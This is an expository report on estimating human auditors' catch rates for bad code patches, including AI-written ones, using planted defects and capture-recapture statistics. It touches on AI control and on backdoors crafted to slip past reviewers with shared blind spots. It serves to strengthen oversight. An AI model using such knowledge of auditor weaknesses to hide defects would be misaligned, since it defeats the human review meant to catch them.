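# Measuring how often human auditors catch bad patches: planted defects and capture-recapture

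## Why an auditor's catch rate is hard to know

Code review is the examination of a change to a program by someone other than its author, usually before the change takes effect. Its value as a safeguard depends on how often reviewers stop the bad changes they look at. Ordinary review records cannot reveal this rate, because a bad change that a reviewer let through looks exactly like a good one in them. Long before AI wrote code, software engineers could estimate the rate by planting known defects in the material under review or by comparing what independent reviewers found. The question has become more pressing because coding agents, AI systems that write and test software with little human help, produce more changes than people can read closely. People therefore read a sample, and the protection they give depends on what they catch in it.

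### Patches, reviews and audits

A patch is a proposed change to a program's code that adds, removes or replaces lines. On GitHub, a website for storing and collaborating on code, a programmer proposes a patch by opening a pull request. Programmers at Meta call the proposal a diff. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) describe Meta's usual review process in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*. The patch's author explains the change and how to test it, then asks one or more colleagues for a review. The reviewers comment on particular lines and the author revises. Eventually, either a reviewer accepts the patch and it merges into the main body of code, or the author abandons it.

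A coding agent follows the same path. Given a feature described in ordinary language, it writes the code, writes and runs tests, looks into any failures and prepares a pull request, as Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) explain in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*

Code review has several purposes besides finding defects. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) mentions passing on knowledge, bringing in new colleagues and keeping a team aware of what its members are doing. A review can do all of this and still miss a serious error, so this report uses the narrower term "audit" for one human examination of one patch, ending in acceptance or rejection. A bad patch has either a defect that should stop it from merging or a backdoor, which is a hidden way into the system that the patch's author added deliberately. Every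 other patch is called sound.

### How much of the code people still read

At some companies AI now writes nearly all the code. Anthropic disclosed in its stock-market filing that its AI model Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the company's code in September 2026. Daily code volume per engineer over the preceding three months was more than 45 times the 2024 level, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. These figures are imprecise because Anthropic did not define a "contribution" or disclose how much of the code goes into use without human edits, as Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) pointed out. Even so, no engineer reads 45 times as much code as in 2024.

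In *Agentic Code Review*, the engineer Addy Osmani (2026) argues that review used to keep up with new code because senior engineers could read code faster than junior ones could write it, but that agents now write it faster than senior engineers can read it. Data from Meta fit this account. Over one year, the number of patches per developer rose by 51% and the lines of code in each human-submitted patch roughly doubled, while the share of patches reviewed within 24 hours fell. Adams and colleagues conclude that a process in which humans read most patches does not scale. Their system reviews and merges low-risk patches automatically, and it has reached more than 25,000 patches a day. If a person needed fifteen minutes to read each one, reading them all would take 6,250 hours a day, the full working day of about 780 people.

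*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines how human review changed at a mid-sized software company as pull requests grew faster than the number of reviewers. The study followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026, by which time the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to 1.5 times. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with at least one human comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. The typical reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month but gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment. The company had unlimited AI budgets and a public output target, so it is probably an extreme case.

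Other evidence suggests that most teams don't fall back on rubber-stamping when they adopt coding agents. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, summarises the November update of a working paper by Fiona Chen and James Stratton, two Harvard economists who studied 655 firms. After firms adopted coding agents, pull requests rose by 35.7%, and active review of each one took 58.5% longer and drew 38.6% more comments. Woodruff, a software writer, had claimed days earlier that most teams rubber-stamp, but withdrew the claim.

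Evidence from open-source projects is mixed too. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular GitHub projects and found no recorded review on 61% of them and visible human participation on only 16%. In projects where both humans and agents contributed, human participation was about 30% for either kind of author, so the lack of review doesn't seem specific to AI code. Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests that no human had reviewed fell from over half in mid-2025 to near the human-written level, about 14%, by early 2026. They also found that agent-written code gets more independent review than human-written code if the developer who set the agent to work counts as an independent reviewer, but less if that developer counts as the author.

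The studies' findings conflict on how much people examine patches. None of the studies measures how often review catches defects, and Duma and colleagues state that they do not assess review effectiveness. Longer reviews and more comments are somewhat encouraging, because an auditor is unlikely to catch a subtle defect without spending time on the patch, but they could also be a result of AI-written code being harder to follow. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a vendor of AI review tools, in which only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

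### The quantities, and what counts as a catch

The catch rate, written *p*, is the probability that an audit of a bad patch rejects it because of its defect. The miss rate is 1 − *p*. The false alarm rate is the probability that an audit rejects a sound patch. It matters because an auditor could reach a catch rate of 100% by rejecting every patch and citing a defect of the right kind, real or not, which would be of little use. Prevalence is the share of reviewed patches that are bad, so it describes the patches rather than the auditor. The review budget is the number of audits, or hours of auditing, available in a period.

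The definition of *p* counts a rejection only if the auditor rejected the patch "because of its defect", which excludes many rejections. Suppose a patch adds a useful feature but also weakens a password check, and the auditor rejects it because it doesn't compile. The agent fixes the compilation error and resubmits the patch with the weakened check still in it. The first rejection delayed the patch but was not a catch. A request for changes that names the password check is a catch, even if the agent then fixes the check and the patch merges the next day.

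Patches are often rejected for reasons other than a defect the auditor found. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises two studies of rejected agent-written pull requests. In the first, researchers classified the rejections by hand and found that most came from reviewers abandoning the pull request, duplicates, and failing builds or tests. In the second, most rejected pull requests closed without a single comment on a line of code, so their records contain little evidence of whether a reviewer had found a defect. A catch rate computed from rejections alone will therefore count some patches as catches even though the auditor never saw a defect in them.

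### What a review log leaves open

Suppose the log is better than that. Auditors have examined 1,000 patches and written down a reason for every rejection, and a second engineer has confirmed that six of the rejected patches were bad for the reason given. How good are the auditors? There may have been six bad patches among the 1,000, in which case the auditors were perfect. Or there may have been 60, in which case they caught 10% and let 54 through. The log would be the same in both cases, as it would in many others:

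| Bad patches among the 1,000 | Prevalence | Caught | Accepted | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6% | 6 | 0 | 100% |
| 12 | 1.2% | 6 | 6 | 50% |
| 60 | 6% | 6 | 54 | 10% |
| 300 | 30% | 6 | 294 | 2% |

The expected number of catches is the number of audits times the prevalence of bad patches times the catch rate. Six catches in 1,000 audits give an estimate of 0.006 for prevalence times catch rate, and any pair of values with that product fits equally well. The estimate is also rough because six is a small count, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 13 catches per 1,000 audits. Auditing ten times as many patches would narrow that interval, but no amount of data of the same kind would separate prevalence from catch rate.

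Trends in the number of catches do not reveal the catch rate either. If catches drop from six in one quarter to three in the next, the agents may be writing better code, or the auditors may be tired and missing more defects. A manager cannot tell which from the log, and the two call for opposite responses.

False alarms are easier to find than missed defects. An auditor with a false alarm rate of 2% would reject about 20 sound patches in those 1,000 audits, more than three times the number of real catches. But each rejection comes with a complaint that a second engineer can check in the ordinary course of work. The 970 or so accepted patches come with no complaint, so nobody has a reason to open them again, and any defects the auditor missed go into the product.

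Silent approvals make even the number of audits uncertain. An approval without comment may follow an hour of careful reading or a glance at the title. Duma and colleagues counted pull requests without comments as unreviewed because they had no empirical way to tell careful reading from a glance. Studies of this kind of record give limited insight into how individual reviewers assess AI-written changes, according to *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026).

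Woodruff notes that the 655 firms received more pull requests, of lower quality by the economists' own model, but saw no significant change in bug reports per developer. Woodruff infers that human reviewers are catching the extra defects. That may well be right, but bug reports include only defects that somebody has noticed and written up, and Woodruff concedes that they are far from a count of outages. The number of reports would also have stayed level if reviewers had missed defects that take a year to surface.

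AI control is the study of how to use AI models safely even if the models might work against their users. Analyses of audit budgets in this field have often assumed a perfect auditor, which makes only the first row of the table possible.

### Where information about misses comes from

The share of bad patches that auditors catch is *C* / (*C* + *M*), where *C* is the number they caught and *M* is the number they accepted. The log supplies only *C*, so the share can't be calculated from the log alone.

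Some of the defects counted in *M* turn up after merging, when a program fails or a later patch repairs an earlier one. Researchers already collect this kind of evidence. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), for example, studies follow-up fixes to merged agent-written pull requests. If engineers later found defects in 14 of the patches that the 1,000 audits had accepted, *M* would be at least 14, and the auditors' catch rate would be at most 6 of 20, or 30%. The true rate could be lower because other defects may remain undiscovered, and it could be much lower for backdoors, which attackers design to stay unnoticed.

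The traces are also easy to misread when they are reported as a rate of problems among merged patches. At Meta, engineers reverted (undid) patches handled by the automatic system a third as often as other patches, and production incidents were a fiftieth as frequent. But the system accepts only patches that already look low-risk, so a low prevalence of defects could produce those figures even if the checking added nothing. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that merged agent-written pull requests were about as likely as human-written ones to introduce bugs, or less likely. That comparison also covers only patches that passed review, and it doesn't separate the quality of the code from the quality of the reviewing. In the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that undid earlier work fell slightly while human review decreased. The researchers take this as evidence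 against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that such measures miss defects.

Three sources provide information about misses. Defects discovered later show that particular audits failed, and so set an upper limit on the catch rate. Planted defects let us count catches and misses directly, because whoever planted them knows where they are. The overlap between independent reviewers' finds lets us estimate how many defects all of them missed.

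## Program testing in the 1970s: planting errors to count the unknown ones

The idea of planting known targets to check whether people notice them came to software from air defence. Operators of SAGE, the computer network that the United States built in the 1950s to detect bombers, watched radar screens for eight hours at a stretch, waiting for rare events such as an unidentified aircraft. People who see nothing for hours stop paying attention, so the system occasionally added artificial aircraft to the screens, much as airports now add pictures of weapons to X-ray images of bags. Because the system had generated these aircraft, it could also count how many each operator noticed.

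Gerald Weinberg proposed doing the same to programmers in *The Psychology of Computer Programming* (1971). A system would insert random errors into a program, record where they were and hide the record from the programmer testing it. The rate at which the programmer found the inserted errors would estimate the rate for unknown ones. Weinberg called this "bebugging", and its main purpose was to train, motivate and evaluate programmers. Overconfident programmers don't look very hard for errors in their own work, but they have more reason to look if they know that somebody else has put errors there. Weinberg admitted that nobody can imitate real bugs as well as a radar system can imitate aircraft, and this remains the method's main weakness.

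At about the same time, Harlan Mills of IBM's Federal Systems Division used planted errors to estimate how many errors a program still contained. Richards (1974) explains the method in detail in *Computer Software*, a report written at the Naval Postgraduate School for the US Navy. Richards dates Mills's report to July 1970, although its number, FSC-72-6015, suggests 1972. The same counts serve Weinberg's purpose, which was to learn about the programmer, and Mills's, which was to learn about the program.

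### How the estimate works

Suppose a colleague plants 20 errors in a program and gives it to a tester, who doesn't know where they are. The tester reports 42 errors, and the colleague's list shows that 12 of them were planted and 30 were not.

The tester has found 12 of the 20 planted errors, or 60%, along with 30 real errors. If those 30 are also 60% of the real errors, the program started with 30 / 0.6 = 50 real errors, and 20 remain. Eight planted errors also remain, but the colleague knows where they are and can remove them.

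In general, if the colleague plants *S* errors and the tester finds *s* of them along with *f* real errors, then

estimated catch rate = *s* / *S*

estimated number of real errors = *f* × *S* / *s*

Richards reaches the same formula by noting that testing should find planted and real errors in the proportions in which the program contains them. The result, rounded down to a whole number, is a maximum likelihood estimate, meaning the number of real errors that makes the observed mix of finds most probable.

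Testers can calculate the estimate before they finish testing. In Richards's example there are 100 planted errors, and early testing turns up 15 errors, of which 10 are planted and five are real. The estimate is 5 × 100 / 10 = 50 real errors, the same as before, but based on much less evidence. If only five of the 15 had been planted, the estimate would have been 200. Richards calculates that if there were 50 real errors, the probability of finding so few planted errors among 15 would be about 0.01, so a tester who saw that mix should conclude that there are more than 50.

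### What has to be true

The estimate assumes that all 30 unplanted finds are real errors. If six are false alarms, the tester has found only 24, and the estimate falls from 50 to 40. The colleague also has to match the tester's reports to the planted errors correctly. A tester who flags the right line of code for the wrong reason has not found the planted error, and counting that report would inflate the catch rate.

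Planting errors must also leave the rest of the search unchanged. A planted error that crashes the program on startup would hide every real error behind it until somebody fixed it. Fixing an error can also introduce a new one, so the number the tester is trying to estimate changes during the test. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report from the Polytechnic Institute of New York, assumes that no fix adds an error. It also begins from what it calls "the rash assumption that basically the process works".

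Most importantly, the method assumes that the tester finds planted and real errors equally easily. The tester can't confirm this from the counts, but without it, finding 60% of the planted errors doesn't imply finding 60% of the real ones. The table shows what happens if the assumption is false. In every row, the tester finds 12 of 20 planted errors and 30 real ones, so the method estimates that 20 real errors remain.

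| Actual catch rate on real errors | Real errors at the start | Real errors remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33 | 3 |
| 60% | 50 | 20 |
| 30% | 100 | 70 |
| 15% | 200 | 170 |

If the planted errors are twice as easy to find as the real ones, the program has 70 errors left instead of 20. If the planted errors are harder to find than the real ones, the estimate is too high, which is less dangerous but wastes testing time.

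Richards requires every remaining error, planted or real, to be equally likely to turn up next. The exact probabilities depend on that, but the estimate requires only that the tester's average catch rate be the same on planted errors as on real ones. If each real error has its own chance of being found, the expected number of finds is the sum of those chances, which equals the number of errors times their average chance. Dividing the number of finds by that average therefore gives about the right number of errors, however much the individual chances differ. The planted errors can also be a mixture of easy and hard ones, since only their average catch rate has to match.

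Sorting errors by difficulty can improve the estimate when the planted and real errors differ in their mix of easy and hard ones. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* gives estimates for errors sorted this way. Suppose that 10 of the 20 planted errors were easy and the tester found nine of them, while the other 10 were hard and the tester found three. If 18 of the 30 real errors found were easy and 12 were hard, then there were about 18 / 0.9 = 20 easy errors and 12 / 0.3 = 40 hard ones, or 60 in all. The pooled estimate of 50 was too low because hard errors made up a larger share of the real errors than of the planted ones.

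This works only if someone can assign each error to the right category, and each category's catch rate then depends on only 10 planted errors. It also doesn't help with errors that are hard to find in ways that none of the planted ones were. According to the same report, when some errors are inherently harder to find, an estimate that treats all errors alike may in effect count only the easier ones.

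Richards suggested modelling planted errors on records of past errors, if good records exist, but pointed out that the nature of the errors still in the program is unknown. Past records also contain only errors that somebody found. Richards concluded in 1974 that the method needed much more research before anyone could plant errors that met its assumptions. Researchers have since tested how closely planted defects resemble real ones.

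### An experiment with 59 professionals

In the same decade, researchers began to measure how well people found errors that the experimenters already knew about. Glenford Myers reported one such experiment in 1978, in *A controlled experiment in program testing and code walkthroughs/inspections*. In it, 59 highly experienced data processing professionals used seven methods to test a small program written in PL/I, an IBM programming language. Some methods involved running the program, and another was a walkthrough or inspection, in which people went through the code together to look for errors.

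Reading the code in this way was as effective at finding errors as the computer-based methods. The most effective methods, judged by both errors found and cost, used pairs of people who tested the program independently and then pooled their findings. Myers also found enormous differences between individuals, and the methods differed in how well they detected certain types of error. A single catch rate for "experienced professionals" would hide both kinds of variation. For example, a team that plants only arithmetic mistakes may learn little about how well its auditors notice a missing permission check.

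Other work from the period suggests that people differed on other programs too. In an experiment by W. C. Hetzel with 39 subjects, the best were two to three times as productive as the worst.

The share of errors a reviewer finds depends on the code as well as the reviewer. Roger House later reviewed a study, probably Myers's, in which programmers had largely failed to find the known errors in a test program. House blamed the poor practices behind much contemporary software, including the test program, rather than the programmers looking for the errors. If he was right, the low catch rate partly reflected the quality of the code. An auditor who catches 60% of planted defects in a tidy codebase might catch far fewer in a tangled one, even if the defects are the same.

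### Measuring an auditor

Mills wanted to know how many errors were left in one program. For an audit programme, the catch rate is usually more useful because it also applies to patches not yet written. It is simpler to calculate, since the real defects can be left out. Someone prepares patches with known defects, auditors examine them without knowing which patches have been planted, and the catch rate is the share of planted patches that the auditors reject because of the planted defect.

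Suppose that auditors catch 24 of 40 planted bad patches. The estimate of *p* is 24 / 40 = 60%. But 40 is a small number, and auditors with a somewhat different catch rate could easily have produced the same result by luck. If the 40 results are independent, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in the observed rate, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/40). The Wilson interval, a method that the statistician Edwin B. Wilson published in 1927, contains every value of *p* for which the observed 60% is no more than 1.96 standard errors away:

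|0.6 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/40)

Solving this for *p* gives a 95% interval of about 45% to 74%. At the lower end, *p* is 0.446 and the standard error is 0.079. Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives 0.154, which is the distance from 0.446 to 0.6. If the exercise were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true catch rate.

At a catch rate of 60%, the six catches in the review log of 1,000 audits suggest that there were about 6 / 0.6 = 10 bad patches, of which about four got through. Allowing for the uncertainty in the catch rate, there were between about 8 and 13 bad patches. The small number of catches adds more uncertainty, since its interval of about 2 to 13 corresponds, at a 60% catch rate, to between about 4 and 22 bad patches. More plants would not reduce this second uncertainty, which depends on how many real bad patches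 the auditors have had the chance to catch. The calculation also assumes that auditors catch real bad patches as often as planted ones.

Planting more bad patches narrows the interval for the catch rate, but slowly. The middle column of this table assumes that auditors catch 60% of the planted patches, and the last column that they catch all of them.

| Planted bad patches | 95% interval if auditors catch 60% | 95% lower limit if auditors catch all |
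|---|---|---|
| 20 | 39% to 78% | 86% |
| 40 | 45% to 74% | 93% |
| 100 | 50% to 69% | 97% |
| 160 | 52% to 67% | 98% |
| 400 | 55% to 65% | 99% |

Going from 40 plants to 160 halves the width of the interval, from about 29 percentage points to 15, because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of plants. A team that expects a catch rate near 60% needs about 92 plants to measure it to within 10 points either way, and about 369 to measure it to within five. At fifteen minutes each, 369 audits would take 92 hours, not counting the time to write convincing bad patches.

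A rough figure is enough for many decisions. Forty planted defects are too few to distinguish a catch rate of 55% from one of 65%, but a result of 24 out of 40 is strong evidence against the assumption that auditors catch nearly everything.

### When the auditors miss nothing

An auditor who catches all 40 planted defects may still have a catch rate below 100%. An auditor with a catch rate of *p* catches all of *n* independent plants with probability *p*ⁿ, so one who catches 95% of bad patches would catch all 40 plants about 13% of the time. The lower limit in the table's last column is the catch rate at which a perfect score would have a probability of only 5%. For 40 plants, that is 0.05 to the power 1/40, or about 93%, so the miss rate could still be as high as 7%.

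If auditors catch all *n* plants, their miss rate is probably below 3/*n*, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. With 100 plants, that limit is 3%. To show a catch rate of at least 99% with 95% confidence, auditors would have to catch 299 plants in a row.

Mills had a different use for a perfect score. In a procedure that Richards describes under the name "Assert, Insert and Test", the tester asserts that a program contains at most *k* real errors, plants *S* errors and carries on testing until all the planted ones have turned up. If more than *k* real errors have turned up by then, the assertion is false. Otherwise the tester accepts it, with a confidence of

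*S* / (*S* + *k* + 1)

The formula gives the chance that the tester rejects the assertion when the program contains *k* + 1 real errors, one more than the tester asserted. The tester will accept this false assertion only if all the planted errors turn up while at least one real error is still missing, so the last of the *S* + *k* + 1 errors to turn up must be a real one. If every order of discovery is equally likely, the probability of that is (*k* + 1) / (*S* + *k* + 1). The formula is one minus this probability.

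With 10 planted errors and an assertion that the program has no real errors, the confidence is 10/11, or 91%. With 19 planted errors, it is 95%. A confidence of 91% is the chance that the procedure would have exposed a false assertion, not the chance that the program is free of errors. The figure is valid only if planted and real errors are equally easy to find. If the one real error is a well-hidden backdoor and the 10 planted errors are typing mistakes, the tester will probably find all 10, stop, and report a clean program with 91% confidence.

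### Why 40 results from four auditors count for less

The calculations so far treat the 40 results as independent, but a team might get them by asking four auditors to examine 10 planted patches each. If some auditors are much better than others, as Myers's and Hetzel's results suggest, one auditor's 10 results will tend to be similar. An observer could partly predict the later results from the first few, so each further result adds less information about auditors in general.

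The usual measure of this resemblance is the intraclass correlation, written ρ (rho). It is 0 if two results from the same auditor are no more alike than two results from different auditors, and 1 if each auditor either catches everything or misses everything. Let *m* be the number of results from each auditor and *V* the variance of a single result. If the results were independent, the variance of their total would be *mV*. Correlation adds ρ*V* for every ordered pair of different results, and there are *m*(*m* − 1) such pairs. The variance of the total is then

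*mV* + *m*(*m* − 1)ρ*V* = *mV* × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

The factor in square brackets, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, is the design effect. Clustering multiplies the variance by this factor, so dividing the number of results by it gives the number of independent results that would carry the same information.

For catches and misses, ρ equals the variance of the auditors' individual catch rates divided by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the average rate. Suppose auditors vary as much as a group whose catch rates are 75%, 65%, 55% and 45%. The average is 60%, the variance is 0.0125, and ρ is 0.0125 / 0.24, or about 0.05. If the rates are 90%, 70%, 50% and 30%, the average is still 60% but ρ is about 0.2. The table shows how this affects a result of 24 catches in 40 audits by four auditors.

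| ρ | Design effect | Equivalent independent results | 95% interval for the catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 40 | 45% to 74% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 21 | 39% to 78% |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 14 | 35% to 81% |

Even these intervals are too narrow, because nobody can estimate ρ well from four people. Suppose the four auditors catch 9, 7, 5 and 3 of their 10 plants. If an analyst treats each auditor's score as a single observation and uses the wider margin that statisticians apply to samples of four, the interval runs from about 19% to 100%.

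Giving the same four auditors more plants helps only up to a point. As *m* grows, the number of equivalent independent results approaches the number of auditors divided by ρ. With four auditors and a ρ of 0.2, that limit is 20, however many planted patches each auditor examines. Forty auditors with one plant each would give 40 independent results if their plants were also unrelated.

If the four auditors do all the company's auditing in equal shares and aren't about to be replaced, the team needs only their average catch rate. Differences between them then don't widen the interval, and 45% to 74% is a reasonable, even slightly cautious, answer. The design effect matters when the team wants to apply the result to auditors it hasn't tested, such as next year's recruits or a contractor's staff. In either case, the individual scores are much less certain than the average. The interval is 60%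 to 98% for an auditor who catches 9 of 10 planted defects, and 11% to 60% for one who catches 3 of 10. Those intervals barely meet, so the two auditors probably do differ, but 10 planted defects are too few to rank all four reliably.

Planted patches create clusters too. Good plants take a long time to make, so a team might write only 10 bad patches and show each of them to four auditors. That also produces 40 results, but if one defect is unusually well hidden, all four auditors are likely to miss it. Here *m* is 4, and with a ρ of 0.3 between results on the same patch the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9, so the 40 results are worth about 21 independent ones. Keeping the same auditors doesn't remove this problem, because the 10 planted defects still stand in for a much larger range of defects that the auditors will meet later. With a fixed number of audits, a team therefore learns more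 from 40 different bad patches than from 10 used four times each, if it has time to write them.

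## Software inspections: estimating missed defects from reviewers' overlap

To plant defects, someone has to invent realistic ones. Capture-recapture instead uses the real defects that another reviewer found. Biologists developed the method to count animals. Suppose they catch 200 fish in a lake, mark them, put them back and later fish again. If a third of the second catch has marks, the 200 marked fish are probably about a third of the population, so the lake holds about 600.

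In the early 1970s S. L. Basin applied the idea to program testing by treating one tester's finds as the marked animals and counting how many of them a second tester also found. Stephen Eick and colleagues at Bell Labs brought it to software inspections in 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004). In an inspection, several people separately search the same document or code for defects, then usually meet to discuss what they found. A literature review cited in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) found that inspections catch 57% of the defects in code and design documents on average.

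After an inspection, someone has to decide whether the document needs another one. As with a review log, a short list of defects could mean that the document is good or that the inspectors were careless. Eick's team used the overlap between inspectors' lists to estimate how many defects remained. They had no document with a known number of defects to test the estimates on, so they asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible. The inspectors thought so, but this is weak evidence because the inspectors didn't know what they had missed.

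### The estimate from two reviewers

Suppose reviewers A and B examine the same code without seeing each other's results. A finds 20 defects, and B finds 15, including 10 that A also found.

| | B found | B missed |
|---|---|---|
| A found | 10 | 10 |
| A missed | 5 | ? |

Reviewer A found 10 of the 15 defects that reviewer B found, so A's estimated catch rate is 10/15, or 67%. If the 20 defects A found are also 67% of the total, there are 20 / 0.67 = 30 defects. The two reviewers found 25 different defects between them, which leaves about five that neither found. By the same reasoning, B's estimated catch rate is 10/20, or 50%.

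In general, let *N* be the number of defects, and suppose A finds each one with probability *a* and B with probability *b*, independently of each other. On average A finds *Na* defects, B finds *Nb*, and *Nab* are on both lists. Multiplying the first two numbers and dividing by the third leaves *N*. If A finds *n*₁ defects, B finds *n*₂ and they share *m*, then

estimated number of defects = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

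This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate from biology. It doesn't require the reviewers to be equally good. It is also Mills's formula for planted errors, with B's finds in place of the planted ones. Unlike planted errors, B's finds are real defects, but they leave out any that B couldn't find.

As with planted errors, somebody has to remove false alarms and match reports of the same defect. The estimate will be too high if a false alarm remains on only one list, or if two differently worded reports of one defect are counted as two defects.

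### Small numbers

The estimate is unreliable when the overlap is small, and it doesn't exist when there is none. Douglas Chapman proposed a correction in 1951:

estimated number of defects = (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1

For A and B this gives 21 × 16 / 11 − 1 = 29.5, almost the same as before. The correction matters more with shorter lists. If A had found four defects and B three, with none in common, the original formula would divide by zero, while Chapman's gives 19.

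A standard formula for the variance of Chapman's estimate is

*V* = (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1)(*n*₁ − *m*)(*n*₂ − *m*) / [(*m* + 1)²(*m* + 2)]

Here *V* is 11.6, so the standard error is 3.4 defects. An interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate runs from 23 to 36, but the total can't be 23 because the reviewers have already found 25. An interval based on the log-normal distribution avoids this by applying the uncertainty only to the number of missed defects, *u*. Its limits for *u* are found by dividing and multiplying *u* by exp(1.96 × √ln(1 + *V*/*u*²)). For A and B, *u* is 4.5 and the factor is 3.7, so adding the 25 defects already found gives an interval of 26 to 42 for the total. Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002), in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, tested log-normal intervals on data from two inspection experiments and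 described when they can be trusted.

A's catch rate is also uncertain, because it is estimated from only 15 defects. The 95% Wilson interval for 10 out of 15 is 42% to 85%.

Small numbers are a bigger problem for audits of patches than for inspections. A document may contain dozens of defects, but most patches contain none that should stop them from merging. Suppose one auditor catches six bad patches among 1,000, and a second auditor rereads all 1,000 and also catches six, including three that the first caught. The first auditor's estimated catch rate is 3/6, with an interval of 19% to 81%, and the second reading took 250 hours at fifteen minutes a patch. To measure the rate to within 10 percentage points, the second auditor would have to find roughly 90 bad patches. That would require about 15,000 audits if 1.2% of patches are bad and the second auditor catches half of them. When bad patches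 are rare, measuring the catch rate with planted ones takes much less time.

### Defects that neither reviewer can see

If the code also contained 20 defects too subtle for either A or B to find, both reviewers would hand in the same lists as before, and the estimate would stay at 30 although there were now 50 defects. They would have missed 25 rather than five. A's real catch rate would be 20/50, or 40%, instead of the estimated 67%, and B's would be 30% instead of 50%.

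The interval of 26 to 42 doesn't include the true number because it allows only for chance. Neither more reviewers with the same blind spot nor more data from A and B would reveal the problem. This matters most for backdoors, because an attacker who knows how A and B work will try to write a defect that both miss.

Statisticians have shown that the problem is not specific to this formula. The missing mass, the probability that the next observation belongs to a class nobody has seen yet, can't be estimated consistently without assumptions about how common the rare classes are. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) therefore bounds the probability that a program's next user meets a defect that testing did not reveal, rather than the number of defects. If *n* user reports include *s* defects that appear only once, the bound is *s*/*n*, so 20 such defects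 in 1,000 reports give a bound of 2%.

The bound is conservative only on average. In their simulation of 20 equally common defects, the calculated value after 25 reports was at least as high as the true value in 53% of runs. The bound is also a poor guide to backdoors, because a backdoor that only its author knows how to trigger could do great harm while adding almost nothing to the probability that an ordinary user will meet a defect.

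### Shared blind spots and different search habits

The estimate can be wrong even if every defect is detectable. If the same defects are hard for both reviewers to find, their lists overlap more than they would by chance, and the estimate is too low. If each reviewer tends to find what the other misses, the lists overlap too little, and the estimate is too high.

To see how large the effect is, suppose that A's chance of finding a defect varies from defect to defect, with an average of *a*, and B's varies with an average of *b*. The expected overlap is then *N* × (*ab* + *c*), where *c* is the covariance between their chances. The covariance is positive if the same defects are easy for both and negative if A's easy defects are hard for B. With many defects, the estimate approaches

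*N* × *ab* / (*ab* + *c*)

The table applies this to code with 60 defects, of which each reviewer finds 30 on average. In the second and third rows, a reviewer finds 80% of the defects that are easy for them and 20% of those that are hard.

| | Expected overlap | Estimated defects | Estimated catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All defects are equally easy | 15 | 60 | 50% |
| The same 30 are easy for both | 20.4 | 44 | 68% |
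| A's 30 easy defects are hard for B | 9.6 | 94 | 32% |

In every row, each reviewer actually catches 50% of the defects. Someone who saw only their two lists could conclude that they catch a third or two-thirds, depending on how much the reviewers tend to find the same defects.

If reviewers talk to each other before handing in their lists, the lists will also overlap too much. Some inspection methods, such as perspective-based reading, reduce the overlap on purpose by having each inspector read from the viewpoint of a different user of the document. That may be a good way to find defects, but it makes the Lincoln-Petersen estimate too high.

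Two reviewers' lists aren't enough to tell which of these is happening. They provide three counts (defects found by A only, by B only and by both), and the model has three unknowns, *N*, *a* and *b*. Some values of the unknowns fit the counts exactly whether or not the reviewers were independent, so the counts can't be used to test the independence assumption.

### Models for more reviewers

With more reviewers, the data also show how many people found each defect, which gives some information about how much the defects differ in difficulty. Software engineers took over four models from biology:

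| Model | Reviewers | Defects |
|---|---|---|
| M0 | Equally good | Equally hard |
| Mt | Differ | Equally hard |
| Mh | Equally good | Differ |
| Mth | Differ | Differ |

The *t* stands for time. Trappers catch fewer small mammals on wet days, and a weak reviewer is like a wet day. The *h* stands for heterogeneity, since some animals are harder to catch than others whatever the weather. Mth multiplies a reviewer's ability by a defect's ease of detection, so a better reviewer is more likely to find any given defect. The model therefore doesn't fit a reviewer who is good at finding security defects but bad at finding arithmetic ones.

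Let *k* be the number of reviewers, *D* the number of different defects they found together, and *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on the numbers of defects that exactly one reviewer found, exactly two found, and so on. For Mt, the maximum likelihood estimate is approximately the value of *N* that solves

1 − *D*/*N* = (1 − *n*₁/*N*)(1 − *n*₂/*N*) … (1 − *n*ₖ/*N*)

Both sides of the equation are the share of defects that every reviewer missed. The left side comes from the combined list, and the right side multiplies the reviewers' individual miss rates. With two reviewers, the solution is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate. M0 uses the same equation but replaces each reviewer's number of finds with the average.

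For Mh, Burnham and Overton's jackknife estimator starts from what would happen if one reviewer had stayed at home. The team would have lost the defects that only this reviewer found, which is *f*₁/*k* defects on average. The combined list falls short of *N* by an amount that shrinks as the team grows. If the shortfall is roughly proportional to 1/*k*, comparing the full team with a team of *k* − 1 is enough to remove it:

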